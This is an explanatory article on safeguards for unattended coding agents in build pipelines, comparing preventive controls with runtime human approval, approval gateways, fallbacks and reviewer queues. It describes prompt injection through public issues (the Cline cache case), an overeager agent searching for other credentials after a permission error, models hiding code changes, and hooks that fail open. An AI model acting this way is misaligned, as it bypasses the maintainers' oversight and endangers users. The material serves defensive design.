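# Built-in preventive controls versus runtime human approval for unattended software agents

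## Unattended software agents and the two kinds of safeguard

A software agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or calling an online service, to finish a task. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, describes such systems as combining at least one generative model with "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools and some discretion in using them. The notice adds that organisations can deploy them "with little to no human oversight".

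An agent works in a loop. The software around the model shows it the current state of the task, the model proposes an action, and the software carries out the action and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next action. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) call this software the harness and include in it the limits on how many steps an agent may take, how long it may run and how much it may spend. Because the model only proposes actions and the harness executes them, a rule or a person can intervene before an action is carried out.

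At a keyboard, that person is the user. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks by default before it runs a command or edits a file, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes, and the developer clicks to approve. An unattended run has no such user. Nobody sits at the keyboard, and there is no screen on which to ask. (Programmers call these runs headless.)

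### How an agent comes to run inside a build pipeline

A build pipeline, also called CI/CD (continuous integration and delivery), is the set of automated jobs that test, package and release software when its code changes. Pipelines ran unattended long before language models, but they ran fixed scripts that a maintainer had written. When an agent replaces the script, the commands depend on what the model reads during that run.

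Much of the research concerns GitHub Actions, the pipeline service of the code-hosting site GitHub. A maintainer writes a workflow, a text file stored with the code that lists jobs and the steps in each job. GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* lists the events that can start a workflow, including a new issue (a bug report or request, which anyone may file on a public project), a pull request (a proposed change to the code), a published release, a manual start and a schedule. A schedule can start a workflow as often as every five minutes, at any hour.

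The job then runs on a machine called the runner, usually a new virtual machine that GitHub supplies for each job. Anything an agent breaks on that machine therefore matters little, and the harm comes from what leaves the machine.

What can leave a job depends largely on its credentials. At the start of each job, GitHub creates a token, a temporary password that lets the job act on the project's code repository. The token works only for that repository and expires when the job ends, or after six hours at most on GitHub's own runners. Maintainers often add other secrets, such as a key for the model provider or a password for the registry where users download the finished package. An agent that runs as a step in the job may inherit workspace files, token permissions and external credentials, according to *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*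 (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026). For its own agent, Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions* specifies read and write access to the repository's contents, issues and pull requests.

An agent may post a comment, apply a label, make a commit or open a change request directly, or it may output text that a later step acts on. Wang and colleagues describe a workflow in OpenAI's own Codex repository in which an agent reads the title and body of a new issue and returns a list of labels, and a second job applies whatever labels are on the list. The agent never changes the issue itself in this design, but text written by a stranger can still reach the job that does.

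These workflows are common. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GitHub code search in September 2026 returned roughly 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's agent, 2,200 to OpenAI's and 1,600 to Google's. Wang and colleagues had earlier collected 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories, starting from a catalogue of AI-assisted components. Neither count gives the number of unattended runs, because both include workflows that wait for a maintainer to mention the agent in a comment as well as those that run on a schedule.

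### The overnight agent

In an imaginary open-source library project, a scheduled job starts an agent at 02:30, while all the maintainers are asleep. The agent has saved instructions to read and label every issue the public has opened since the previous night, update the library's dependencies (the outside packages it builds on), and open a change request for each update. If the tests pass and the maintainers have already merged changes that are not yet released, the agent can also trigger a release, which publishes a new version to everyone who installs the library.

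The library is invented, but the parts of the example are ordinary. One typical use given in Anthropic's documentation for scheduled cloud tasks is a job that reads new issues every weeknight, labels them and assigns owners. Anthropic's training lesson *CI/CD integration and deployment* shows how to give an agent tools for releasing software and rolling back releases.

To prevent endless loops, GitHub ignores most events caused by a job's own token, so code that the overnight agent pushes with that token will not start another workflow. An explicit request to start a workflow is an exception. If the maintainers gave the token permission to make such requests, the agent can start the release workflow, which runs on a separate machine with its own secrets. Those secrets include the publishing password, so the agent can cause a release without having the password itself.

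When an issue or a change request starts Anthropic's agent, the software first checks that the person behind the event has write access to the repository. Under the default settings, someone without write access therefore cannot start the agent by opening an issue. The check does not apply to scheduled runs, which have no author, so the agent still reads that person's issue during its 02:30 run.

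### Four causes of harm

Anthropic's article on auto mode sorts the reasons for a dangerous action into four.

The agent may be overeager, meaning that it understands the goal but goes further than its users would allow. For example, the registry might refuse the overnight agent for lack of permission, and the agent might then search the runner, find a token a maintainer left there for another purpose, and use it. Anthropic's internal incident log records a similar case in which an agent hit an authentication error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. This behaviour is hard to catch because each step looks like reasonable troubleshooting.

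An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what an action will affect. For example, the overnight agent might delete a branch (a parallel copy of the code) because it thinks the branch is left over from its own work the night before, when the branch contains a maintainer's unfinished work.

In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content that the agent reads. For example, an issue might contain a plausible bug report followed by a paragraph telling the agent to run a command. Something similar happened to Cline, a company that makes a coding agent. Cline ran one workflow in which an agent sorted incoming issues and another that published releases each night. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, explains that both workflows kept their downloaded packages in a cache under the same name. The cache outlasted the runner, so an issue that hijacked the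 sorting agent could plant files there, and the release job would load those files and expose its publishing secrets. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), someone used a compromised publishing token at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February 2026 to release an altered version of its command-line tool. The altered version installed a second, legitimate program on users' machines and did nothing worse. By 11:23 a.m., Cline had published a corrected version and revoked the token.

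Last, a model may pursue a goal of its own. The overnight agent might favour an edit that it expects a maintainer to reject, and so leave it out of the change request's description. The evidence for this is thinner and has been changing. Anthropic's auto mode article reported no such behaviour in practice. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update found no dangerous coherent goals in its model Claude Mythos Preview, but did find a willingness to take misaligned actions to complete a task, which sounds closer to overeagerness. Later case studies from Anthropic's alignment researchers cover models that act on their own motivation against a user's instructions, for instance to protect another model. The examples of failure in these studies include altering records and hiding a code change.

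Other authors classify the risks differently. NIST adds models with deliberately planted backdoors. Willison names only two problems, accidental damage and prompt injection, and worries more about injection. Anthropic's response to all four of its causes is to block the action, so a safeguard that checks actions doesn't need to identify the cause. The cause does matter if the safeguard relies on the agent to ask for help. An agent that has mistaken a colleague's branch for its own doesn't know it should ask, and an attacker who controls the agent's instructions can tell it not to.

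### When the decision is made, and who makes it

Safeguards for unattended software agents differ in when the decision to allow an action is made and in whether a person or a machine makes it. The decision can come before deployment or during the run, when a particular action is under consideration. People often conflate these two differences when they contrast human approval with automated controls, as though people were involved only in the former.

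With human approval, the harness pauses a proposed action during the run and sends it to a person to decide, a step known as runtime escalation. The request should reach that person through a separate verification channel, one that the agent cannot write to or answer, such as a prompt on a maintainer's phone.

An automatic reviewer is a second model that allows or blocks actions during the run in place of a person. Auto mode, one of Claude Code's permission modes, works this way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another example, a classifier that monitors for models trying to break out of a test environment. It blocks the attempt before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a human, who learns of the decision after it has been made.

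A preventive control is a limit that someone chooses before deployment and that the surrounding system enforces whatever the model decides. The maintainers can give the token fewer permissions, restrict the network addresses that the runner may reach, or leave the release tool off the list of tools the agent may call. (GitHub's own Agentic Workflows builds several such limits into one system.)

The remaining combination, in which a machine decides before deployment, is less familiar. A program could inspect each workflow file and reject unsafe ones before they take effect. Wang and colleagues built a tool that finds flaws that make workflow files unsafe, but it reports them and leaves the decision to people.

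| Safeguard | Who decides | When | The overnight agent tries to trigger a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | A person | During the run | The run pauses until a maintainer answers |
| Automatic review | A second model | During the run | The second model allows or blocks the release |
| Preventive control | A person | Before deployment | The token lacks the permission, so the request fails |
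| Automated check of the workflow file | A program | Before deployment | The check has already rejected a file that would grant the permission |

A person decides what a preventive control will block, perhaps months before the run and in working hours. The control is still the easiest of these to misclassify, because it acts during the run, when a request fails and no person is involved, so it looks like a machine's decision. The person who set it could not consider the particular case. Maintainers who withhold the release permission stop a malicious release at 02:30, but they also stop an urgent security fix. Someone approving at runtime can tell the two apart, at least in principle, provided that someone is there.

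According to Anthropic's documentation for its scheduled tasks, a task's saved instructions do not count as consent to actions during the run, even if a maintainer wrote "trigger a release" into them. A stored prompt proves only that an authorised session saved it. What the task can reach depends on the repositories, network settings, variables and connections to outside services that its owner chose separately.

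A single system can mix these arrangements. In Anthropic's training lesson, a release tool needs no approval in the development environment. In staging, the rehearsal environment, it needs an engineer's approval or an already approved merge, and in production a named release manager must authorise a change ticket. A small program checks for that authorisation, and if it fails to run, the release is blocked. Engineers call this failing closed, as opposed to failing open, where the release would go through. The production gate combines both kinds of safeguard, because a person decides on a specific release, as in runtime approval, and a machine enforces the decision, as in a preventive control. The decision can also come after the agent's work. A change request that the agent opens overnight can stay unmerged until a maintainer reads it in the morning, whereas a published release reaches users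 at once.

GitHub already requires human approval at one point in this process. When a workflow uses its job token to open a change request, the automatic tests on that request wait until someone with write access approves them. At 02:30 nobody does, so the tests run a few hours late. For other actions, waiting may leave a vulnerability open or a job half finished, and a system that doesn't wait has to allow or refuse the action without a person's decision.

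Isbarov and colleagues, who study attacks on fully automated pipelines, treat human approval as a different way of deploying an agent and exclude it from the defences they test. They reason that a maintainer who withholds approval for a run blocks every attack but also loses the service, because the agent never starts, while a maintainer who grants approval exposes the agent to the same attacks again. This argument concerns approval of a whole run. Approval of single actions could be more selective, but it needs someone to answer while the agent works, and an unattended agent may run when no one can.

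## How an action is sent to a person for approval

Suppose one maintainer of the imaginary library is still awake at 02:30 when the overnight agent tries to trigger a release. The request is a tool call, which consists of the name of a tool and its arguments (the values that specify what to do, here the package name and version 4.2.0). Before the call runs, an approval system has to pick it out from the agent's other calls, hold it, show it to the maintainer, and make sure the call that runs is the one the maintainer approved.

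### From the agent's call to the maintainer's phone

Most actions should be allowed or blocked without asking a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a gate that first blocks any action on a forbidden list, then allows any on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. The paper sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do, so labelling an issue would go through automatically, but publishing a release would not.

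A rule can also depend on a call's arguments. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes controls for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. The proposed policy requires approval for a call that changes the number of running copies of a production service, but rejects the call outright if it sets that number to zero. Other systems let the agent run freely until a risk signal appears. Zhou and colleagues give sensitive data, an irreversible operation and low confidence as examples of such signals.

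The harness then suspends the run and must save its place, because a person may take minutes or hours to answer. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, a developer can mark a tool as always needing approval or supply a function that determines whether each call needs it, as OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* explains. When a call needs approval, the run returns a list of pending calls and a snapshot of its state instead of a final answer, according to OpenAI's *Results and state*. The program can store the snapshot and continue from it after the decision. In Anthropic's toolkit, a check before each tool call can allow the call, deny it, ask a person or defer it. Deferring ends the agent's turn, and the developer can resume the call later.

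Next, the request has to reach the maintainer by a route the agent does not control. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill built a reference system for this (*Approve What, Exactly?*, 2026). It puts a gateway, a program on a separate machine, between the agent and everything consequential the agent can change. When a call needs approval, the gateway stores the call and gives the agent only a reference number. It sends the approval page straight to the person's phone, so the agent never handles the page or the answer.

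In Podala Narasimha's design, the reviewer sees who requested the action, the agent's reason, the exact arguments and a dry-run diff, which compares the system before and after a simulated change. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends also showing how to undo the action. For the release, the maintainer would want to see at least the version number, the exact commit and the changes since the previous release.

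If the agent writes the approval page, the maintainer is approving the agent's description of the call, which may be wrong or incomplete. The gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built composes the page from the call itself and puts the agent's explanation in a collapsed box labelled as untrusted. They tested agent-written and gateway-written pages on 15 language models acting as approvers. The models caught 30% of harmful requests with the agent's page and 98% with the gateway's. With the gateway's page, they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, mostly because of a flaw in the test materials. No people took part, so these figures don't measure how often a maintainer would notice a problem, but they suggest that the agent's descriptions often left out what an approver needed to know.

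If the maintainer approves, the harness loads the saved state, runs the call and gives the result to the agent, which then continues. In OpenAI's toolkit, a rejection also goes back into the saved run, so rejecting one call doesn't have to end the task.

### Tying the answer to one call

An approval for version 4.2.0 should not work for version 4.2.1, or for any second release. Payment systems faced this problem earlier. Kodathala and colleagues point out that European rules for remote payments require the code that authorises a payment to be linked to the amount and payee shown to the payer, and that changing either invalidates the code.

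Their gateway does the same for tool calls. It first rewrites the call in a standard form, together with details such as the session and an expiry time, and computes a hash $h$ of the result. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the input changes. The gateway then computes a second hash,

$$c = H(h,\ \text{id},\ n,\ g),$$

where id identifies the approval request, $n$ is a number used only once, and $g$ is the hash of any wider permission the person chose to give, such as "allow similar", or empty if there is none. (The actual formula also includes a fixed label for the protocol version.) The maintainer's phone signs $c$ with a passkey, a secret key held on the device, and the gateway checks the signature with the matching public key. It marks the approval as used and runs its own stored copy of the call. If the agent sends different arguments when it returns with its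 reference number, the hashes do not match and nothing runs.

The hash fixes the arguments, but not everything they refer to. If the call is "publish the main branch" and a colleague merges another change while the request is waiting, the package changes even though the arguments stay the same. A release request should therefore name an exact commit or, better, the hash of the finished package. The phone also signs $c$ without displaying what it stands for, so the maintainer still depends on the gateway to show the right page.

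Other systems set the scope of an approval differently. OpenAI ties an approval to the identifier of one call, unless the developer extends it to every later call of that tool in the same run. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) allows both broad and specific consent. A person signs a mandate that lists what the agent may do, which actions need fresh approval and when the mandate expires. Each later request shows whether the action falls within the mandate and whether a person approved that specific action. A package registry could therefore require specific approval for releases.

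In *SUDP* (2026), a separate custodian holds the password or key and uses it only for the operation the person signed for. The overnight agent could then trigger an approved release without holding the publishing password. GitHub's separate release job already keeps the password from the agent, but by default it doesn't wait for anyone's approval.

Binding of this kind is far from universal in developers' tools. Kodathala and colleagues could measure it in eight approval mechanisms from agent toolkits. Three kept the approved call fixed until it ran, one did so partly, and four allowed it to change. They also read the toolkits' interfaces and found none that produced a signed record an outsider could verify. A team can add these protections itself, but a developer who only switches on approval may not get them.

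### What a separate channel adds

The main benefit of getting approval through a channel the agent doesn't control is that the agent cannot answer for the person. Kodathala and colleagues count an approval as independent only if someone who completely controlled the agent still could not produce it. A "yes" typed into the agent's own chat fails this test, as does a passkey stored on the agent's machine.

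A separate channel also prevents text in the agent's context from counting as consent. An issue might contain the sentence "the maintainers have approved this release", and a model could treat it as real approval. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), only the most recent human message whose signature the system has verified can authorize a tool call.

But a maintainer who doesn't know that an updated dependency is dangerous will not learn it from a prompt that accurately reads "publish version 4.2.0", whatever channel delivers it. In experiments, Kodathala and colleagues found no measurable benefit from a second device over a confirmation page that trusted software displayed on the agent's own machine. This is weak evidence against using a phone, since the approvers were simulated and a phone is mainly useful if the agent's machine is compromised. It does suggest that most of the benefit in ordinary cases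 comes from what the page shows.

The channel that delivers a request doesn't ensure that a reviewer is available or attentive. Reviewers tend to pay less attention as requests accumulate, and a maintainer who is asleep won't answer a prompt on their phone.

### Commands, plans, finished changes and releases

The maintainer could be asked to approve something much smaller or larger than a release. A small request might cover a single command. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed developers of agent products at IBM. One had built an agent that asks for confirmation before it runs a function that deletes a policy. The reviewer of a command knows exactly what will run, but may not know why it is needed or what comes next. A long task can also produce many commands. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests grouping them, so an agent asks once to write five files.

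A plan gives the reviewer more context and requires only one decision. Another IBM developer lets users change a customer-support agent's plan if they are not satisfied with it. But a plan such as "update the dependencies, then run the tests" doesn't yet contain the exact calls to hash. The agent may also read something halfway through that changes how it carries out the plan.

A reviewer who receives a finished change can read every altered line and see the test results. Podala Narasimha's design lets agents open change requests without approval, even for production systems, because a person reviews and merges the result. This suits an overnight agent because the change can wait until morning. But by then the agent has already run the commands that produced the change, so the review protects the main code but not any secrets the agent exposed while working.

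A release is a person's last chance to stop code from reaching users, and it may combine many changes that different people reviewed separately. Approval is of little use if the approver can no longer stop the release. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a team that requires the approver to see the hash of the exact package and to be able to cancel the release before anything changes in production. The book recommends tracing an action from approval to its lasting effect to check that a refusal prevents it, a check that the author's own approval queue failed.

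Some actions may be too dangerous to send to a reviewer. In Podala Narasimha's scheme, an agent needs approval to delete something in a development environment, but in production the system blocks the deletion without sending it for review.

### The gates that GitHub already has

GitHub has a built-in way for maintainers to require a person's approval before a release. They define an environment, a named deployment target such as "production", and attach rules that a job must satisfy before it can use that environment. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, they can list up to six people or teams as required reviewers. Each reviewer needs at least read access to the repository, and only one has to approve the job.

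If the library's maintainers protect their release job this way, the overnight agent can still start the release workflow, but the job will wait for approval. They should also store the publishing password as a secret of the protected environment, because GitHub withholds those secrets until a reviewer approves. A reviewer opens the run, selects the environment, and approves or rejects the job, with an optional comment. After approval, the job can read every secret in the environment. After a rejection, the workflow fails, according to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*.

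The reviewer can respond to an approval request from a phone. GitHub (2021) added deployment reviews and push notifications to its mobile app. This gives maintainers a separate channel for approvals, provided the agent does not hold a reviewer's credentials.

Originally, a required reviewer on GitHub who started a deployment could also approve it. GitHub announced an option to prevent this in *Actions* (2023), but maintainers have to switch it on. By default, administrators can also bypass the rules and force a waiting job to run, which maintainers may want to change.

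GitHub's approval gate covers a whole job. This works well for a release job that runs a fixed script, because the reviewer can read the script beforehand. If the job runs an agent, the reviewer is approving whatever the agent then does with the environment's secrets, which is much closer to approving a plan than a command. It is safer to run the agent in an earlier job and have a fixed script publish the release.

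GitHub repositories can add rules that let an outside service, such as a monitoring system, approve deployments automatically, so a protected environment does not always involve a person. On GitHub's Free, Pro and Team plans, required reviewers are available only for public repositories, so a small company with private code may have to pay for a higher plan or build its own approval step.

### How common approval is

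Human involvement of some kind is common in deployed agents. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed practitioners between July and October 2025 and analysed 86 systems in production or pilot use, 68% of which ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. Intervention could include a user reading the output and replying, so the 68% is not the share of systems with a formal approval gate. A survey of 21 production systems, cited by Kodathala and colleagues, found some form of runtime approval in 15.

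The numbers are lower in the IBM interviews by Lee and colleagues. Of the 35 developers interviewed, 7 described workflows in which users confirm, approve or revise the agent's actions, and 9 described access control, which limits the data and tools the agent can use.

Each developer analysed the controls for one risk that their team had tried to reduce, so a product with an approval step for some other risk would not count. The developers also all worked for one company. The results therefore don't show that only a fifth of agent products have human approval, and the difference between 7 and 9 is very weak evidence of which safeguard is more popular.

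All of the IBM products were user-facing, so the person who confirmed an action was often someone already using the agent. But agents can also work unattended. In 15 of the 20 detailed case studies that Pan and colleagues conducted, the agent could work without anyone waiting for an immediate response. Some of those systems processed requests in overnight batches.

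## What happens when nobody is there to answer

Suppose that at 02:50 the overnight agent requests approval to publish version 4.2.0, and this time every maintainer is asleep. With no answer, the approval system has to apply whatever fallback the maintainers chose. This will happen on most nights to an agent that works only at night, so the fallback will determine the outcome of more requests than the maintainers will.

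### What a system can do with an unanswered request

If nobody answers an approval request, the system can wait, refuse the action, allow it, end the run, let the agent try a safer approach, or pass the request to another person or system to decide.

| Fallback | What happens to the release | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | The request stays open until a maintainer answers | The job may run out of time, or the facts may change |
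| Refuse | The release does not run, and the agent goes on to other work | An urgent fix is late too |
| Allow | The release runs | The approval step gives no protection at night |
| End the run | The agent stops | The rest of the night's work is lost |
| Safer route | The agent prepares the release and leaves it for the morning | The agent may look for a way around the refusal instead |
| Another decider | A second model or another person answers | That decider may be wrong, or also absent |

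When nobody answers an approval request, a system that allows the action fails open, while one that refuses it or ends the run fails closed. Besanson (2026) argues for failing closed and proposes SARC, a design for enforcing rules on an agent while it runs. In SARC, any rule that sends an action to a person must also set a deadline. In the paper's example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to 600 seconds for a manager, and the system denies it if the manager hasn't responded by then. Besanson's reason is that a rule that allows actions after a timeout has no effect whenever reviewers are overloaded or away. An attacker who knew about such a rule could get an action allowed by requesting it at night, when reviewers are likely to be away.

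A refusal can delay an urgent fix, and it can also leave work half done. If a library consists of two packages that depend on each other, and the system lets the agent publish one but not the other, users get a combination that nobody has tested. It is therefore better for the agent to ask for approval before the first step that is hard to undo than in the middle of a sequence.

Ending the run is harsher than refusing a single action. In SARC's pseudocode, the agent chooses another action if a manager says no, but a timeout aborts the run. The overnight agent would leave its remaining labels and dependency updates undone because nobody answered a question about the release. That may be sensible if repeated requests suggest that someone has hijacked the agent, but it seems wasteful when a maintainer has slept through one prompt.

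### What Claude Code does

Claude Code has several of these fallbacks, and Anthropic has changed one of them. Anthropic explains that when the second model in auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal and an instruction to find a safer approach and not try to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

An unattended run usually has no user to ask. When Anthropic first described auto mode, the software ended the run at that point. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, which covers the current version, the blocked action does not run but the agent keeps working. (A developer can avoid this by connecting a tool that receives permission prompts.)

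The new behaviour saves the night's work when the blocks were false alarms. But Anthropic described the old limit as a backstop against a compromised or overeager agent that keeps trying, and without it such an agent gets more attempts. If the second model missed one dangerous attempt in ten, and the attempts were independent, an agent that tried 20 times would get through at least once with probability $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. Real attempts aren't independent, so this is only an illustration. A team that wants repeated blocks to end an unattended run now has to set that up itself.

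Anthropic recommends a mode called `dontAsk` for build pipelines. It refuses every call that would otherwise produce a prompt, so the run never waits. Read-only commands still run, as do calls approved in advance by the team or at runtime by the team's checking program. Qoder, a coding tool from another vendor, has a similar mode. In November 2026, Anthropic added a setting that makes ordinary terminal sessions refuse calls that would need a prompt instead of waiting for an answer.

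These modes turn runtime approval into a preventive control, so the agent can't do anything useful that the maintainers didn't foresee. A team that approves very little in advance is close to the case Isbarov and colleagues describe, where withholding approval protects the project only because the service isn't provided.

At the other extreme, a mode called `bypassPermissions` runs almost everything without asking. Anthropic recommends it only inside isolated containers or virtual machines.

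### When the check itself fails

A team can write its own check, called a hook, that Claude Code runs before each tool call. If the hook crashes or times out, Claude Code by default continues without its decision, according to Anthropic. A mistyped file path is enough to disable the check. A hook that exits with code 1, the usual sign of failure on Unix systems, does not normally block the call either, because a hook must exit with code 2 to block it.

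This default is a particular problem for human approval. Suppose the maintainers write a hook that sends a prompt to a phone and holds the tool call until someone answers. If everyone is asleep, the hook times out and Claude Code moves on to its remaining permission rules. If those rules allow the release command, the release runs without anyone's approval.

The maintainers can make the hook fail closed by setting `onFailure` to "block". Claude Code already fails closed when the second model in auto mode gives no verdict, so the action does not run. Because one tool can fail open or closed depending on which part breaks, a team should test each part. Anthropic suggests deliberately leaving out the hook's script and checking that Claude Code blocks the next command.

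### How long a request waits for a busy reviewer

If the system waits, the cost depends on how long an answer takes. Besanson models the reviewers as a queue, with a formula long used for call centres:

$$W_q = \frac{P_{\text{wait}}(c, \rho)}{c\mu - \lambda}.$$

Here $W_q$ is the average time a request waits before a reviewer starts on it, $c$ is the number of reviewers on duty, $\mu$ is the number of requests one reviewer can decide per hour, and $\lambda$ is the number of requests that arrive per hour. (Besanson defines $\lambda$ for one agent, so for several agents it is the sum of their rates.) $\rho = \lambda/(c\mu)$ is the share of the reviewers' time that requests take up. $P_{\text{wait}}$ is the probability that a new request finds every reviewer busy, and with a single reviewer it equals $\rho$. The denominator is the reviewers' spare capacity, so the wait grows very quickly as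 that capacity runs out.

If one reviewer can decide 10 requests an hour and 8 arrive per hour, then $\rho = 0.8$ and the average wait is $0.8/(10-8) = 0.4$ hours, or 24 minutes. At 9.5 requests an hour, the average wait is $0.95/0.5 = 1.9$ hours, almost five times as long for less than 20% more requests. At 10 or more requests an hour, the queue grows without limit.

| Requests per hour | Average wait, one reviewer | Average wait, two reviewers |
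|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 minutes | 0.4 minutes |
| 8 | 24 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| 9 | 54 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| 9.5 | 1 hour 54 minutes | 1.7 minutes |

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a prototype that Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, built before auto mode existed. A small model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sensitive ones went to a person on Slack. If the remaining 10% all went to a person, an agent that proposed 80 actions an hour would send 8 approval requests an hour. Zhou shelved the prototype when auto mode came out. The article is a customer story published by Anthropic, and it doesn't report how many requests the prototype sent or how long people took to answer.

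Besanson argues that a team with an overloaded queue gains more from halving its requests than from adding reviewers. The team would do this by telling the agent about the rules so that the agent plans around them. The formula doesn't support the argument for waiting time. At 9.5 requests an hour with one reviewer, halving the requests cuts the average wait to about five and a half minutes, while adding a second reviewer cuts it to under two. Halving the requests is probably cheaper, though, and interrupts the reviewer less.

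Besanson also suggests dealing with slow answers by tightening the rule so that the system asks earlier. But according to the paper, a tighter rule produces more requests, so this could make the queue longer.

The model assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate. But if ten scheduled agents start at 02:30, many of their requests will arrive together, and the average wait will be longer than the formula gives. The model also assumes that the reviewers are always on duty.

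### Nights and weekends

Suppose instead that reviewers work from 9 to 5 on weekdays, which is 40 of the 168 hours in a week. They are away for four weeknights of 16 hours each and one weekend of 64 hours, from Friday at 5 p.m. to Monday at 9 a.m. A request that arrives at a random moment in a gap of length $g$ waits $g/2$ on average for someone to arrive, and the chance of landing in that gap is $g/168$. The average over all requests, including those that arrive during working hours and wait for nobody, is therefore

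$$\frac{4 \times 16^2/2 + 64^2/2}{168} = \frac{2560}{168} \approx 15.2 \text{ hours}.$$

About 58% of requests wait more than six hours, because they arrive in the first 10 hours of one of the four weeknight gaps or the first 58 hours of the weekend gap: $(4 \times 10 + 58)/168 = 0.583$. Under SARC's ten-minute deadline, the system would deny about three quarters of all requests only because they arrived out of hours.

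On average, the overnight agent waits slightly longer for approval than an agent that asks at a random time. If it asks at 02:50, it has to wait 6 hours and 10 minutes for the office to open on a weekday, and more than 54 hours on a Saturday.

These figures count only the time until someone arrives, and that person may find a backlog. If agents send one request an hour around the clock, 64 will be waiting on Monday morning. A reviewer who decides 10 an hour needs about seven hours to clear them while new ones keep arriving. If the agents send 8 an hour, 1,344 requests arrive each week, but one reviewer working 40 hours can decide only 400, so the backlog grows every week. When the same reviewer was always on duty, requests arriving at this rate waited an average of 24 minutes.

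### Where the run stops

Whether a system can wait until morning for approval depends on where in the pipeline it waits. If the agent pauses inside a job, the runner stays occupied and the job's credentials get closer to expiring. On GitHub-hosted runners, a job that started at 02:30 loses its six-hour token by 08:30, half an hour before the first maintainer arrives on a weekday. If a maintainer approves the release at 09:05, the job can no longer carry it out.

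A gate between jobs doesn't have this problem. If the release job needs approval to use a protected environment, it occupies no runner while it waits, and GitHub creates a fresh token when it starts. The agent's job can finish normally at 03:00, and the release can wait for days. When a decision may come late, it is therefore much better to request it between two jobs.

Instead of pausing while it waits for an answer, a job can save the run and end, and a later job can resume it. Claude Code's option to defer a tool call works this way. The deferral has no timeout, but Claude Code keeps the saved session for only 30 days by default.

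A deferred session is saved on the disk of the machine that ran it, so a job on a temporary runner would have to copy it elsewhere before finishing. Deferral also works only if the agent made a single tool call in that turn. If it made several, Claude Code ignores the deferral and applies its normal permission rules, so a team that relies on deferral should make sure those rules block a release.

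### How late an answer can be

Besanson compares the wait for human review with the action's reversibility window, the time during which someone can still undo the action at acceptable cost. If the average wait is longer than the window, Besanson treats human review as ineffective for that action.

The comparison makes most sense when the agent has already acted and a person reviews the result. A maintainer can remove a wrong label at any time, so a 15-hour wait does little harm. A bad merge is easy to reverse until the next release. A published release is much harder to undo, because each user who installed it has to remove it separately. Cline took about eight hours to replace the altered release of its tool, less than the average office-hours wait.

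If the system holds an action until someone approves it, there is nothing to undo yet, so the deadline should depend on how long the task can wait. A routine release can wait until Monday, but a fix for a vulnerability under attack may not be able to wait an hour. SARC uses one number for both deadlines. In its purchasing example that number is 600 seconds, which the organisation chooses with its lawyers and the business owner. The paper doesn't derive it from how long a purchase order stays reversible. A team would do better to set the two deadlines separately, since actions that are hard to reverse can often wait.

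### Approvals that go out of date

The facts can also change during a long wait. Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, give the example of an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. It approves a claim of $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200, which requires senior review. The approval was valid when the agent gave it, but it no longer justifies the payment.

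An approval tied to an exact call can still rest on outdated information. Suppose someone reports at 06:00 that one of the updated dependencies in version 4.2.0 contains malicious code. At 09:05, a maintainer approves the release, and the approval names the hash of the finished package. The hash matches because the package hasn't changed since the agent asked. But if the approval page shows only what the system knew at 02:50, the maintainer won't see the report there. The approval can also become outdated if the report arrives later, while the release job is waiting for a runner.

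The longer a release waits, the more likely it is that something relevant to it will change in the meantime. If such changes happened at random times, once every two days on average, the chance of one would be under 1% during a 24-minute wait and about 27% during a 15-hour wait.

Bhadane and colleagues propose that the system record every fact, rule and permission that an approval relied on. If any of them changes, the approval lapses, and reversing the change doesn't restore it. The system checks again immediately before the action and must allow no changes between that check and the action.

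They tested this on 42 scripted cases against a system that never rechecked approvals. Their design found 15 approvals that later events had invalidated. It stopped 14 of the actions in time and started a recovery for one that had already taken effect. The comparison was easy to win, and they say the test does not show an advantage over other systems that check at the last moment. They acknowledge that a simple check of the amount before payment would have caught the $7,200 claim. Two of the four authors list addresses at what appears to be a company selling such controls.

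Any request that may wait overnight seems well worth checking at the moment of execution. Claude Code runs a deferred call's hook again when the run resumes, so a team can put the check there. But the check can only use changes that reach the system. A warning on a public mailing list about a dependency won't stop the release unless something feeds it into the check.

### Agents that stop when authority is missing

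An agent could recognise that it lacks the authority for an action, not take it, and record what is missing, instead of asking for approval and waiting. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) calls this informed abstention. The agent's next tool call is blocked, but the task continues another way.

They describe three reasons for an agent to stop. A required detail may be missing, such as which employee should get a bonus. The agent may be unable to confirm something it relies on, such as whether an earlier step worked. Or there may be an authority gap, meaning the next step would make a commitment or a high-impact change that nobody has explicitly approved.

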